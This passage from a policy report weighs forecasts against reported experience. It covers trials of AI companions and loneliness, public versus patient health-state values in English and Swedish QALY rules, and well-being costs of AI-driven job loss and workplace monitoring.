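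The researchers attribute the lower well-being mainly to seeing less of other people. Each standard deviation of heavier use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time spent with people in person, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives the estimated effect of heavier use through lost company:

−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.02 standard deviations

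That association is very small, and it might not be causal, because Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey. People who became depressed may have withdrawn from their friends and filled the time with the app. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once the researchers allowed for people's earlier well-being and later use.

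People who form relationships with an AI are often unhappy already. In a January 2026 survey by the French research center CRÉDOC, 23% of adults under 40 had used an AI for psychological support or as a friend or lover. CRÉDOC (2026) links these relationships to distress and loneliness. Comparing users with non-users would therefore make companions look harmful even if they had no effect.

### Why the results differ

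The trials compared different things, so their results contradict each other less than they seem to. The table lists the main randomized comparisons.

| Trial | Length | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Daily personal conversations with usual habits | Lonelier, less satisfied with life |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm AI with cold AI | No difference in emotional or social health |
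| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Personal topics with political ones | Slightly worse emotional health |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Personal topics with freely chosen ones | Slightly lonelier |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Agreeable AI with neutral AI | Less satisfied with social contact |
| UBC Psychology | 2 weeks | Chatbot with a journal | Better mood, no less lonely |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | Two weeks without AI with one day without | Less lonely, same mood |

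Only the French trial and the one by Zhao and colleagues compare more use of AI with less in people's ordinary lives, and both suggest that more use makes people lonelier. The trials that compare one chatbot with another can show which design is better, but not whether using either is better than using none.

The choice of outcome matters as much. The chatbot in British Columbia improved mood but not loneliness, while two weeks without AI reduced loneliness but didn't improve mood. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that its companion cheers people up even if it doesn't make them less lonely. The French trial is unusual because it found harm on every kind of outcome it measured.

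Studies that assign people to use an AI may also understate how well it works for those who want one. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. A French retiree who has to confide in a chatbot every evening for a survey panel may get less from it than someone who downloaded a companion app after a breakup. But the effects of chosen use are hard to measure, because the breakup also affects how lonely that person is. Researchers could recruit people who are about to start using a companion and ask a random half to wait a few months. They could then compare users with non-users who also wanted a companion.

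No trial in the table lasted longer than four weeks. Enjoyment of the warm chatbots was still declining at the end of the British trial, and in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the people who had had ChatGPT accounts the longest benefited most from going without it. Both findings suggest that results after a month may be more favorable to AI than results after a year would be. But people who get nothing from a companion can stop using it, as a quarter of the Character.AI users had.

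### What people expected of the month

The forecasts in the previous experiments were about single conversations and were mostly too pessimistic. Forecasts for a whole month could easily be too optimistic, but the trials were not designed to test this. The French *Questionnaire* measured how satisfied participants were with their lives before and after the 28 days, but not how satisfied they expected to be. Kirk and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues also list no forecast of the AI's effect on well-being among their main outcomes. The British participants did rate how likely they were to seek an AI companion in future, but someone can plan to use a companion without expecting it to make them happier.

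The only comparison left is the weakest kind, between an opinion poll and a separate experiment. The Americans who told Pew that chatbots hurt lonely people seem too pessimistic given the relief people feel after 15 minutes with one, but the French results are consistent with their answers. That doesn't prove them right, because Pew asked about people who use chatbots for loneliness, and the French participants were ordinary adults.

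Users may be worse at foreseeing the effect than people who have never tried a companion. They know that the conversations feel good, but a dinner with friends that never happened is much harder to notice. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three versions of an AI, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. That version left people less satisfied with their social lives in the three-week trial.

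The same researchers did record one kind of forecast. After a single conversation with an agreeable or a neutral AI, 592 participants predicted how discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had talked to the agreeable AI expected to need 0.18 standard deviations more effort to make themselves understood, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. The researchers did not measure how the later conversations went. If the forecasts were too pessimistic, participants might never find out, because they would be less likely to have those conversations.

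The price that people put on AI is another imperfect guide to its benefits. Fréget and colleagues pointed out in their plan that people might demand more money to give up AI for a week even if it had not made them any happier. Zhao and colleagues accepted only participants who were willing to go without it for $40 a week, and these people evidently expected to lose something by giving it up. On average, their mood didn't suffer and they became less lonely. They may still have been right about the price, since doing without AI can make work more tedious in ways that a survey of well-being would not detect. But the study excluded people who would have demanded more than $40, and they might have missed AI more.

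### When the conversations end

Users can lose a companion when a company changes its product or a service fails. Kirk and colleagues mention circumstantial reports of distress in such cases. Their trial provides more systematic evidence, because when it ended, everyone lost access to the AI they had been talking to for a month.

After the last session, participants could say goodbye to the AI, although this took extra time. 44% did, and the odds were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the AI only once. Those who said goodbye reported more sadness about the end of the conversations, averaging 65.6 on a 100-point scale, compared with 35.9 for those who did not. This makes it unlikely that they were all just being polite.

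Saying goodbye rarely made people feel worse. At four of the five settings, 2.0% to 3.5% of people felt more negative afterwards. With the coldest model, 15.8% did, perhaps because its replies to a personal farewell were indifferent. How a companion behaves at the end may therefore affect how much its loss hurts, and companies control that behaviour when they retire a product.

The trial took its last measurements on the day the conversations ended, so it can't show how long the sadness lasted. Participants also knew from the start that they would have the AI for only four weeks. Someone who loses, without warning, a companion they have confided in for two years could react much more strongly. The ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks with no measurable effect on their mood are an even poorer guide to that person's reaction. They had mostly lost a tool, were paid to do without it, and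 knew when they would get it back.

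## How health services choose between public forecasts and patients' experience

To decide which treatments to pay for, health services need to know how bad each illness is to live with. They can ask healthy people to imagine having the illness or ask patients who have it. The two groups often give different answers, so health services have long had to choose which to use.

### Quality-adjusted life years

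Many health services measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which combine the length of life with its quality. Each state of health has a value, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead (McTaggart Cowan, Tsuchiya and O'Cathain, *The impact of disease adaptation information on general population values*, 2010). Ten years in a state valued at 0.7 come to 7 QALYs, so a treatment that raises someone from 0.7 to 0.9 for those ten years adds 2 QALYs.

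Researchers usually assess patients' health with a short questionnaire, such as the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. With three possible answers to each question, the EQ-5D distinguishes 243 health states, and a newer version with five answers distinguishes 3,125. Researchers then look up the patient's state in a value set, which assigns a value to each state. The dispute is about whether those values should come from the public or from patients, since patients describe their own health in both cases.

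One option is to have members of the public imagine each health state, often using a time trade-off. For *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, interviewers asked people whether they would rather live for 10 years with a described form of this severe skin disease and then die, or live for a shorter time in full health. They varied the shorter time until the person had no preference. Someone who finds 7 healthy years as good as 10 years with the disease gives it a value of 0.7. People can give a state a value below zero if they think it is worse than death.

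The other option is to ask people to value their own current health. *Swedish experience-based value sets for EQ-5D health states* used such valuations from about 45,000 people in Sweden. A person with a bad hip, for example, answers the time trade-off question about living with that hip.

A time trade-off measures more than feelings, though. Someone may correctly foresee being fairly happy in a wheelchair and still be willing to give up years of life to keep walking. The gap between the public's and patients' valuations is therefore not strictly a prediction error, although an overly gloomy forecast will lower the public's valuation.

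### When the choice of values reverses a decision

*Patient versus general population health state valuations* compares how 483 people with low back pain valued their own health with how the public valued the same health states. The patients' values averaged 0.731, and the public's averaged 0.632.

Suppose a health service is considering two treatments that each cost £90,000 per patient. One is an operation that cures lasting back pain, so the patient spends the next ten years in full health. The other is a heart drug that gives someone with the same back pain 4.5 more years of life but does nothing for the back. If v is the value of living with back pain, the gains in QALYs are:

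operation: (1 − v) × 10

heart drug: v × 4.5

Suppose also that the service pays up to £30,000 per QALY. This is the middle of the £25,000 to £35,000 range that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, 2026) uses when advising the health service in England on what to fund.

| | Operation | Heart drug |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained, using the public's value | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Cost per QALY | £24,500 | £31,600 |
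| QALYs gained, using patients' value | 2.69 | 3.29 |
| Cost per QALY | £33,500 | £27,400 |

The service pays for the operation and rejects the heart drug if it uses the public's value, but does the opposite if it uses the patients' value. The patients' value is higher, which makes extra years with back pain worth more and curing the pain worth less.

### How far patients and the public disagree

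Patients usually give their own health a higher value than the general public gives the same health state. Wilson, Hansen and colleagues call this a near-universal finding among people who value their own health with the EQ-5D in *A comparison of injured patient and general population valuations* (2014).

The gap can be much larger for severe illness than the 0.1 for back pain. *Predictive ability of the American Society of Anaesthesiologists physical status classification system* reports a value of 0.34 on the Swedish scale for the worst of the 243 states, whereas members of the public often rate the most severe states as worse than death. But few people in the worst state can answer a survey, so the Swedish figure probably depends heavily on answers from people who were less ill.

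Patients seem to judge illness more leniently than the public only when they judge their own state. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* describes a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values when both judged imaginary states. When the researchers used time trade-offs, patients' values were lower than the public's. Patients gave higher values when they judged their own state and the public had to imagine one. This may partly explain why two meta-analyses disagree about whether there is a systematic difference, as *The EORTC QLU-C10D discrete choice experiment for cancer patients* points out.

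Adaptation is probably not the only reason for patients' higher values. In back pain, the gap was smaller for people with chronic pain (0.092) than for those with acute pain (0.115). If adaptation were the main cause, it should be larger for people with chronic pain, because they have had longer to adapt. Perhaps people with acute pain valued their condition more highly because they expected it to pass. Patients also know things about their condition that a short description leaves out, such as how much of the day they feel well.

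Mental illness may be an exception. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* reports some evidence that people who have had mental health problems give lower values than the public, because they consider mental problems worse relative to physical ones. However, the people in that research judged described states rather than their own health.

The Swedish survey asked people about their own health, and anxiety and depression lowered the values more than problems in any of the other four areas. This fits the evidence that people adapt less to depression than to most conditions. But it doesn't show that Swedes with depression rate it worse than the public does. Nearly all kinds of problems, but not trouble with usual activities, lowered the Swedish values less than those in a British set based on imagined states. The public may therefore underestimate how bad depression is compared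 with a bad hip, while still overestimating how bad both are.

### The rules in England and Sweden

NICE and its Dutch counterpart use the public's values, while Sweden has preferred patients' values, according to *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences*. England and Sweden changed their rules in 2026.

On 27 August, NICE adopted a new value set for the version of the EQ-5D that offers five answers to each question (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). The values are based on the preferences of 1,200 people in the UK (NICE's figure from 2025), so England still relies on the public to value quality of life.

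Even replacing one set of public values with another can change which treatments look cost-effective. When researchers recalculated past decisions for NICE, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59% for medicines that did not lengthen life. An increase of that size would take a medicine from £20,000 to £31,800 per QALY, with no change in its price or its effect on patients. Treatments that lengthen life tended to become more cost-effective, as the heart drug did in the example. Lamb warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. He was writing for the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, whose members sell medicines, but NICE's own figures are consistent with his warning.

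In Sweden, the Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency (TLV) makes this decision. In its 2003 advice, reprinted in *Nya allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2025), TLV said it preferred the values given by people in a health state to the average values given by a population that had only had the state described to them.

TLV's current guidelines, *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), took effect on 1 October. The values must start from asking patients who are in the health state how they experience their quality of life. Companies can ask patients to value their health directly, for example with a time trade-off, or give them a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D. If they use a questionnaire, they must name the value set.

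The new wording requires only that patients describe their health, and no longer rules out the public's values or ranks them lower. A company could give patients the EQ-5D and convert their answers with a public value set, as NICE wants companies to do. Sweden now has such a set too. TLV's *Mall för hälsoekonomisk analys*, an optional template for applications, also has a space for the value set but doesn't prescribe one. However, when TLV proposed the guidelines, it said this part would change nothing in substance, so in practice it may still prefer patients' values.

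### Taxpayers' money and patients' knowledge

The main argument for using the public's values is that taxpayers fund the health service. *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden* reports that the EuroQol Group, which is responsible for the EQ-5D, takes this view. The Swedish agency replies that people with a condition know it best and that the values should reflect how people adapt to it.

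Taxpayers are surely entitled to decide how much to spend and on whom, but that does not mean they know what an illness is like, just as a homeowner paying for repairs still needs a surveyor to assess the damage. The argument for using the public's values is stronger where people disagree about what matters, such as whether an extra year of life is worth more than relief from pain, because patients' experience cannot settle that question for the public.

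*A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* raises another objection to patients' values, that patients might exaggerate their illness to get more funding for it. If many did, their values should be lower than the public's, but they are usually higher. Respondents to a general health survey also have little reason to exaggerate, since no particular treatment depends on their answers.

A more serious worry is that people may adapt partly by lowering their hopes. Suppose two runners develop arthritis and both later rate their health at 0.8. One has taken up swimming and enjoys it as much as she enjoyed running. The other has stopped expecting to get through a day without pain. If the health service takes both ratings at face value, it will conclude that a cure is worth equally little to each of them, even though the second runner's rating reflects lower expectations.

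Menzel, Dolan and colleagues (2002), in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, examined whether adaptation makes patients' ratings a morally questionable basis for allocating resources. They rejected most of the arguments that it does but accepted several, and concluded that health services should use neither patients' ratings alone nor those of people imagining the illness. They argue that even if the public's judgment turns out to be the best guide to what society values, the people giving it must clearly understand how patients rate their own lives.

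Counting adaptation can also reduce the help that patients get. In the back-pain example, the operation gains 27% fewer QALYs under the patients' value than under the public's, so the case for curing pain weakens as people cope better with it. But the patients' value also strengthens the case for keeping them alive. If the public rates a disability as worse than death, saving a disabled person's life counts as a loss, which is hard to defend when that person wants to live.

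A health service can reduce this effect by paying more per QALY for severe conditions, as TLV does. However, TLV judges severity partly by patients' quality of life, so adaptation could also make a condition look less severe.

### Telling the public about adaptation first

As a compromise, Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and colleagues proposed that health services keep asking the public but first inform people about adaptation. Brazier (2005) discusses their work in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*.

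McTaggart Cowan and colleagues describe an early test in which Ubel's team asked people to recall an upsetting event and think about how their feelings had changed since. Afterwards, they rated quality of life with paraplegia more highly.

A similar exercise also influenced choices about saving lives. For *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) asked 359 people to compare programs that saved healthy people with programs that saved people who had paraplegia or would develop it. Those who had done the exercise valued saving people with paraplegia more highly. The exercise also nearly eliminated the difference between how they valued saving people with existing and new paraplegia, which suggests that until then they had been thinking mostly about the shock of becoming paralyzed.

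The same researchers then tried the exercise with 1,117 Americans and four chronic conditions, and this time it did not change how people valued the conditions. In *Considering adaptation in preference elicitations* (2008), Damschroder and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have changed how people expected to feel without changing how much they would give up to avoid the illness. If so, better forecasts alone would not close the gap between patients' valuations and the public's.

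People may give up years of life because they dread having an illness on their minds. *Thinking about it*, based on 1,173 surveys in the United States, found that answers to time trade-offs were related to how often and how intensely people had negative thoughts about their health. People were often willing to give up a lot of life expectancy to avoid conditions that patients seem largely to adapt to.

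Hearing from patients may work better than thinking about one's own past. McTaggart Cowan and colleagues interviewed 200 people in two South Yorkshire towns about three health states, mild, moderate and severe rheumatoid arthritis, without naming the disease at first. Half valued the states, listened to recordings of three patients describing how they had adapted, and then valued the states again. Their values rose for most of the states. Younger and healthier people were more likely to raise theirs, perhaps because they had known less about illness.

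The other half heard the recordings before giving any values, and their first answers did not differ significantly from the first group's second answers. So the first group don't seem to have raised their values just because they were asked the same question twice. But the interviewer played the recordings and discussed them with everyone, so both groups may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

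A health service that played only recordings of patients who adapted would replace one bias with another, because those patients don't represent the ones who never did. It would be fairer to tell people how many patients adapt, how much they adapt and how long it takes, and to include recordings of some who did not.

### Why losing a job differs from falling ill

Someone who adapts to paraplegia still has paraplegia, so their rating describes life with it. But a worker who lost a job to a machine five years ago may have found another since, which seems to be mostly how the German workers recovered. Averaging the ratings of everyone who lost a job would therefore mix people who are still unemployed with people who no longer are.

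To apply the QALY method to automation, a government would need separate values for being out of work and for working again, and an estimate of how long people spend in each state. The values might stay fairly accurate as AI spreads, but people could spend much longer out of work if whole occupations disappeared. Averages from workers displaced in the past would then understate the harm.

Automation also differs from illness in that a firm chooses it and so bears responsibility for the harm it causes. When a health service takes patients' adaptation into account, it may give them less help with a harm it did not cause. If a government based compensation for automation on how displaced workers felt a few years later, the firm responsible would owe less to the workers who had coped best. The argument that those who pay should set the values is also weaker for automation. Taxpayers fund treatment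 that any of them might need, whereas a firm's owners can profit from automation with little risk of losing their own jobs to it.

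## How much weight policy should give to forecasts and to experience

A government that compensates displaced workers or limits monitoring has to estimate how much harm it is preventing. It can start from what people fear or from what people who have been displaced or monitored have reported. It also has to decide how much feelings should count.

### Counting choices or counting feelings

Economists usually judge how good an outcome is for someone by how much that person would give up to get it. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility. They distinguish it from experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't mind which toaster he uses, so both have the same decision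 utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

Similarly, a worker who wrongly expects to be miserable for years after a layoff might accept a large pay cut to avoid one. A government that judged people's welfare only by their choices would have to treat the pay cut as worth it to her. The advantage of using choices is that people can consider everything they care about when they choose, including things that don't affect their mood.

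Counting only feelings creates the opposite problem. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, point out that a government that did this might treat a rise in paraplegia as harmless because people adapt to it so well. In a time trade-off, the typical colostomy patient would have given up 18 months out of ten years of life to have normal bowel function again, even though these patients' moods were similar to other people's.

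Patients do not seem to overstate their well-being to people who know about their illness. Loewenstein and Ubel telephoned people with Parkinson's disease, telling half that the call came from the clinic that treated them and the other half that it came from university researchers surveying the area. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction. In another study, people with diabetes or emphysema rated their own illness as less bad than healthy people rated it, but both groups used the scale in the same way for 26 other circumstances, such as a long commute. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that the adaptation is real and that people want their health back for reasons other than mood.

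A government that counts feelings also has to choose which ones. The long-term unemployed Germans had good days but low life satisfaction, so a measure of momentary feeling would show that unemployment did them almost no harm. People's memories of an episode can also differ from how they felt during it. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, doctors prolonged a colonoscopy, an internal examination of the bowel, by about a minute for half of 682 patients. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the whole procedure as less bad than the others did. People judge a past episode mostly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Someone who has just found work may therefore understate how bad two years of unemployment were.

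Life satisfaction is a reasonable compromise for most policies on automation. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which British officials use to compare policies, recommends it over momentary feeling for most purposes because it combines people's emotions with their judgment of how well their lives meet their goals.

### Treating both as evidence

Loewenstein and Ubel argue that neither measure is good enough alone. For individual decisions, they want governments to tell people how others have felt in the same situation and then let them choose. For collective decisions, such as how to divide a budget, they suggest bringing together a random sample of the public. Experts would explain the findings of research on experience, and participants would weigh them against other things they value, such as freedom or a wide range of opportunities.

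Kahneman and colleagues are closer to this view than they may seem. They apply their theory only where someone has already judged that feelings are a relevant measure, and they do not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters.

Informing people is difficult, however. In one of Ubel's experiments, people chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the remaining 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with one of four complications. More than 90% of participants said they would rather have any of the complications than die, yet most chose the first operation. Ubel's team tried several ways of correcting this mistake, with little success. Stories from patients can also worsen people's decisions by drawing attention away from the statistics. A citizens' panel on automation that heard from one ruined translator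 could neglect the statistics in the same way.

Loewenstein and Ubel also admit that the right mix of measures depends on the context, which would let a ministry pick whichever measure suits its plans. The ministry would have less room to do this if it asked displaced workers how displacement feels and informed citizens how much to spend on it, as a health service could do with illness.

### Deprivation, consent and status

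The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object to judging people's situation by their satisfaction, because people adapt to deprivation. Someone who has been poor or excluded for years may stop wanting what seems unattainable, and then report being content. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Sen and Nussbaum propose judging people's situation by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

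Their objection also applies to decision utility, since a worker who has given up hope of skilled work may ask for very little compensation. But a government that relies on capabilities has to decide which ones matter, and may overrule people who are content for good reasons.

The objection matters more in some cases than in others. The Germans who stayed unemployed did not become more satisfied over five years, so their ratings still reflected the harm. The objection is stronger for monitoring at work. If warehouse workers stop minding that software times their visits to the toilet, the practice may be harmless or they may no longer expect any better, and a satisfaction survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

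Some wrongs don't affect feelings. Suppose an employer secretly reads its employees' private messages and nobody finds out. The employees' life satisfaction stays the same, but the employer has still done something they would have refused to allow. Adler (2013) makes the general point in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* that people have preferences about things outside their own minds, so a survey of their mental states is poor evidence of whether they have got what they want.

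People also care about indignity out of proportion to how long it lasts. Loewenstein and his colleagues asked people how much healthy life they would give up for a better final month, such as one with more say over their treatment. The median answer for a single improvement was more than seven months. Being dismissed by an automated email may likewise matter to people beyond the few days of distress it might cause, although nobody seems to have asked what they would give up to avoid it.

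Consent and fair treatment therefore need rules of their own. A government can require employers to disclose monitoring without first proving that secrecy makes anyone unhappy.

### What six years after a job loss add up to

When a harm measurably lowers life satisfaction, a government can add up the losses over time. The table shows Odermatt and Stutzer's estimates, adjusted for income and other circumstances, of how far each person's life satisfaction was below its earlier level after a job loss.

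| Year after the job loss | All newly unemployed | Plant closures |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.818 | 1.083 |
| Second | 0.457 | 0.635 |
| Third | 0.295 | 0.521 |
| Fourth | 0.219 | 0.241 |
| Fifth | 0.210 | 0.182 |
| Sixth | 0.161 | 0.136 |
| Total, in point-years | 2.16 | 2.80 |

If the first-year loss had lasted all six years, the total for the newly unemployed would have been 6 × 0.818 = 4.91 point-years. Someone who assumes that displaced workers go on feeling as they do at first would therefore estimate more than twice the actual harm. The workers themselves were less pessimistic and forecast that the loss would shrink to 0.375. If it had shrunk to that level in a straight line, the total would have been 3.58.

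HM Treasury still officially values one point-year at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Its *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the main manual for judging public spending, refers officials to the 2021 guidance for this figure. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that an MP asked the Chancellor in June whether she would update that guidance, and she announced no plan to do so.

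At £13,000 per point-year, and counting later years the same as earlier ones, the six years cost:

- on the reported losses: 2.16 × £13,000 = about £28,100
- on the straight-line version of the workers' forecast: 3.58 × £13,000 = about £46,500
- if the first-year loss had persisted: 4.91 × £13,000 = about £63,800

These amounts are illustrative, since they apply a British monetary value to German data on life satisfaction, and they exclude lost pay. Even the lowest may be too low, because people who had lost a job were still 0.168 points below their old level of life satisfaction after the first six years. Ten more years at that level would add 1.68 point-years, almost as much as the first six years combined. Life satisfaction was also already 0.108 points lower in the second year before the job loss and 0.217 points lower in the last, perhaps because people expected to lose their jobs or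 because things were already going badly at work.

The average also understates the losses of people who never find work. Suppose that 10 of every 100 displaced workers are still unemployed after six years and that their first-year loss never shrinks. Each of them loses 4.91 point-years, worth £63,800. For the average to be 2.16, the other 90 must lose about 1.85 each, worth £24,100. If the government paid everyone the average of £28,100, it would give those 90 people £4,000 too much each and the 10 unemployed people almost £36,000 too little each.

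HM Treasury's figure for the benefit of having a job, apart from the pay, avoids some of this difficulty. The benefit is 0.46 points a year, valued at £5,980, and officials can multiply this by the time each person spends out of work. The World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report 2026* (2026) gives a larger drop of 0.7 points for becoming unemployed. Either calculation would still leave out any harm that remains after people find a new job.

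### Combining forecasts with past experience

Sometimes a government has both a forecast and a report of experience, and they disagree. If both are estimates of the same thing, such as the change in life satisfaction three years after displacement, it can average them and give the more accurate source more weight. Statisticians commonly weight each source by the inverse of its squared error:

weight = 1 ÷ (typical error)²

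In an example with invented numbers, workers forecast that displacement will change their life satisfaction by −0.6 points, and such forecasts typically miss by 0.4. People displaced earlier reported a change of −0.2, which is typically within 0.2 of the truth. The weights are 1 ÷ 0.16 = 6.25 for the forecast and 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 for experience, so the combined estimate is:

(−0.6 × 6.25 − 0.2 × 25) ÷ (6.25 + 25) = −0.28

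If earlier displacement is a poor guide to displacement by future AI, past experience could easily be off by 0.6 points. The weight on past experience then falls to 1 ÷ 0.6² = 2.78, and the estimate moves most of the way to the forecast.

| | Past experience transfers well | Past experience transfers poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error of past experience | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Share of the weight on the forecast | 20% | 69% |
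| Share of the weight on experience | 80% | 31% |
| Combined estimate | −0.28 | −0.48 |

If past job losses are a poor guide to those caused by current AI, surveying more people who lost their jobs in the past would hardly help. Even if researchers measured past experience perfectly, an error of about 0.57 would remain from the difference between past and future, and the estimate would only move from −0.48 to −0.47. Surveying the first people displaced by current AI would be more useful, even if there were only a few hundred of them.

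The formula assumes that neither source is consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. If forecasts are usually 0.2 points too pessimistic, as the German ones were, the government should first correct the forecast to −0.4, which changes the two estimates to −0.24 and −0.34. But this correction is also based on past workers, so it may not apply to AI either.

The formula also assumes that the errors in the two sources are unrelated. But workers may base their forecasts on what happened to friends who were laid off years ago. Both sources could then be wrong about AI for the same reason, and the combined estimate would look more reliable than it is.

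### Whether past job losses are a guide to AI

The German workers seem to have recovered mostly by finding new jobs. A bookkeeper who lost her job to software in 1995 could move into an office job that computers couldn't do. If AI keeps improving quickly, it may be able to do a displaced worker's next job by the time she has trained for it, and many other people may be looking for work at the same time.

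In the earlier example, if 40 of every 100 displaced workers stayed unemployed instead of 10, the average loss over six years would rise from 2.16 to 3.08 point-years, even though unemployment and re-employment each felt the same as before. That would still be less than the 3.58 in the straight-line version of the workers' forecast, but much closer to it.

HM Treasury recommends relying on reported well-being where people badly mispredict their feelings, but warns that this is less suitable when a change has not yet happened in some form. Displacement by AI is only partly new, since it may change how long people are out of work more than how unemployment feels. A government could therefore keep existing estimates of how unemployment feels and use employment records to update its estimates of time out of work every few months. Surveys could not show a change in life satisfaction after five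 years until much later.

A harm can look larger when it is valued from experience rather than from forecasts. HM Treasury describes a study for the water company Anglian Water that valued sewage flooding inside a home at about £145,000 per property, based on the life satisfaction of people who had been flooded. A survey of what people would pay to reduce the risk of such flooding gave about £102,000. The methods differ in several ways, and other things may have made the flooded households less satisfied, but the comparison suggests that people don't always exaggerate harms they haven't experienced.

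### Retraining and income support

Replacing a displaced worker's pay would not make up for all the harm, and people who design support may overlook this. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which charity donors guessed, on a scale from 1 to 10, how much homeless people valued different needs. The donors guessed 8.84 for physical needs, such as food, and 6.81 for psychological needs, such as purpose. The homeless people rated both at about 8.5.

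Retraining can address both kinds of need if it leads to work. Under the assumptions above, keeping one person from becoming long-term unemployed saves 4.91 − 1.85 = 3.06 point-years, or about £39,700. The well-being benefits alone would therefore cover the cost of a £6,000-per-person course if it prevented long-term unemployment for about 15% of the people who took it. HM Treasury calls such a threshold a switching value. It is useful here because officials can ask whether 15% is realistic without first agreeing on how AI will affect employment.

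Income support has a further justification, because money is worth more to people who have little of it. HM Treasury gives a formula for this:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

If displaced workers have half the national median income, the weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.5. Each £1,000 of support would then count as about £2,500 of benefit. Averaging everyone's life satisfaction would leave out this adjustment, and small gains for millions of customers could then outweigh a severe loss for a few thousand clerks.

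It makes sense for a government to prepare for a worse outcome than the best estimate. It can't displace a few workers as a trial and then give them their old occupation back, and it needs time to set up courses and hire advisers. If the pessimistic forecasts prove right and it hasn't prepared, workers will lose years they can't get back, whereas it can close courses that turn out not to be needed.

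The government can wait to see who needs money before paying it out. Spending on support that grew with time out of work would rise automatically if AI made jobs harder to find and stay low otherwise. More of the money would also go to people whose hardship does not show up in averages. However, some people might look for work less urgently, and those who need retraining in the first month should not have to wait a year for it. Offering courses early, along with longer-lasting income support, would reduce the wait for retraining but not the weaker incentive to look for work.

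### Limits on workplace monitoring

An employer can introduce monitoring software at one site, see how people react and switch it off. Where such a trial is possible, the public's general forecasts should count for little once there are results. A regulator could allow an intrusive practice for a year and renew the permission only if the employer showed that workers, including those who quit, were no worse off.

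The trial should measure stress and feelings during the working day as well as life satisfaction. HM Treasury warns that small changes are unlikely to register in life satisfaction. A program that counts keystrokes, for example, could make every working day a little worse without lowering anyone's life satisfaction rating from 7 to 6.

People tend to judge a problem by how intense it is at first, so they can easily underrate small harms that last. Suppose a dismissal scare lowers someone's life satisfaction by 0.3 points for one year, and a tracking device lowers it by 0.05 points for ten. The device does more total harm (0.5 point-years compared with 0.3), although few people would predict that.

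Some effects of monitoring software remain after it is switched off. Workers dismissed partly because of its scores do not automatically get their jobs back, and employers may keep the records for years. A regulator could therefore forbid dismissals based on the scores during a trial and require employers to delete the data afterwards.

Whether employers may monitor people in secret or in their own homes is a question of consent and privacy, so a trial can't settle it, however satisfied workers say they are afterward. If most workers predict that they would object to being filmed, that forecast is evidence that they do not consent, even if they would later get used to it.

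### Rules for AI companions

Nobody has to use an AI companion, so the case for leaving the decision to the user is stronger. Loewenstein and Ubel favor information over prohibition for this kind of choice. But the user's experience may be misleading, because an app can make someone feel better after each chat and lonelier over a month. A regulator should therefore give more weight to loneliness and life satisfaction over several months than to users' ratings right after a conversation.

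An app could tell new users what trials have found, for example that people assigned to daily personal conversations ended the month slightly lonelier. Loewenstein and Ubel's evidence suggests that this might have little effect, especially if new users also see enthusiastic reviews from other users. The app would also mislead people who had sought out a companion if it presented results for ordinary adults as though they applied to them.

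Trials are easier to run for companion apps than for job loss. Before allowing a company to promote its app as a remedy for loneliness, a regulator could require a trial that randomly assigns half of willing new users to wait. The results would have to cover everyone who started, including those who deleted the app.

Even a small average effect could justify rules about design. Suppose that daily use of a companion lowered life satisfaction by 0.1 points for a year. At £13,000 per point-year, the cost would be £1,300 per user, or £1.3 billion for a million users. This effect is hypothetical, and if daily use raised life satisfaction instead, the same calculation would count in favor of companions. Regulators therefore need to know the direction of even a small effect before millions of people are using the product.

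Some decisions are hard to reverse once people have become attached to a technology. A regulator can stop new sign-ups for AI companions with little harm to people who have never used one, but a sudden ban would take companions away from people who have relied on them for years. No trial has measured how those users would feel about the loss. Until one does, their forecasts are the best evidence available, and a regulator should be more cautious about cutting off existing users than about turning away new ones, for instance by requiring long notice before a service closes.

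### What a government should measure

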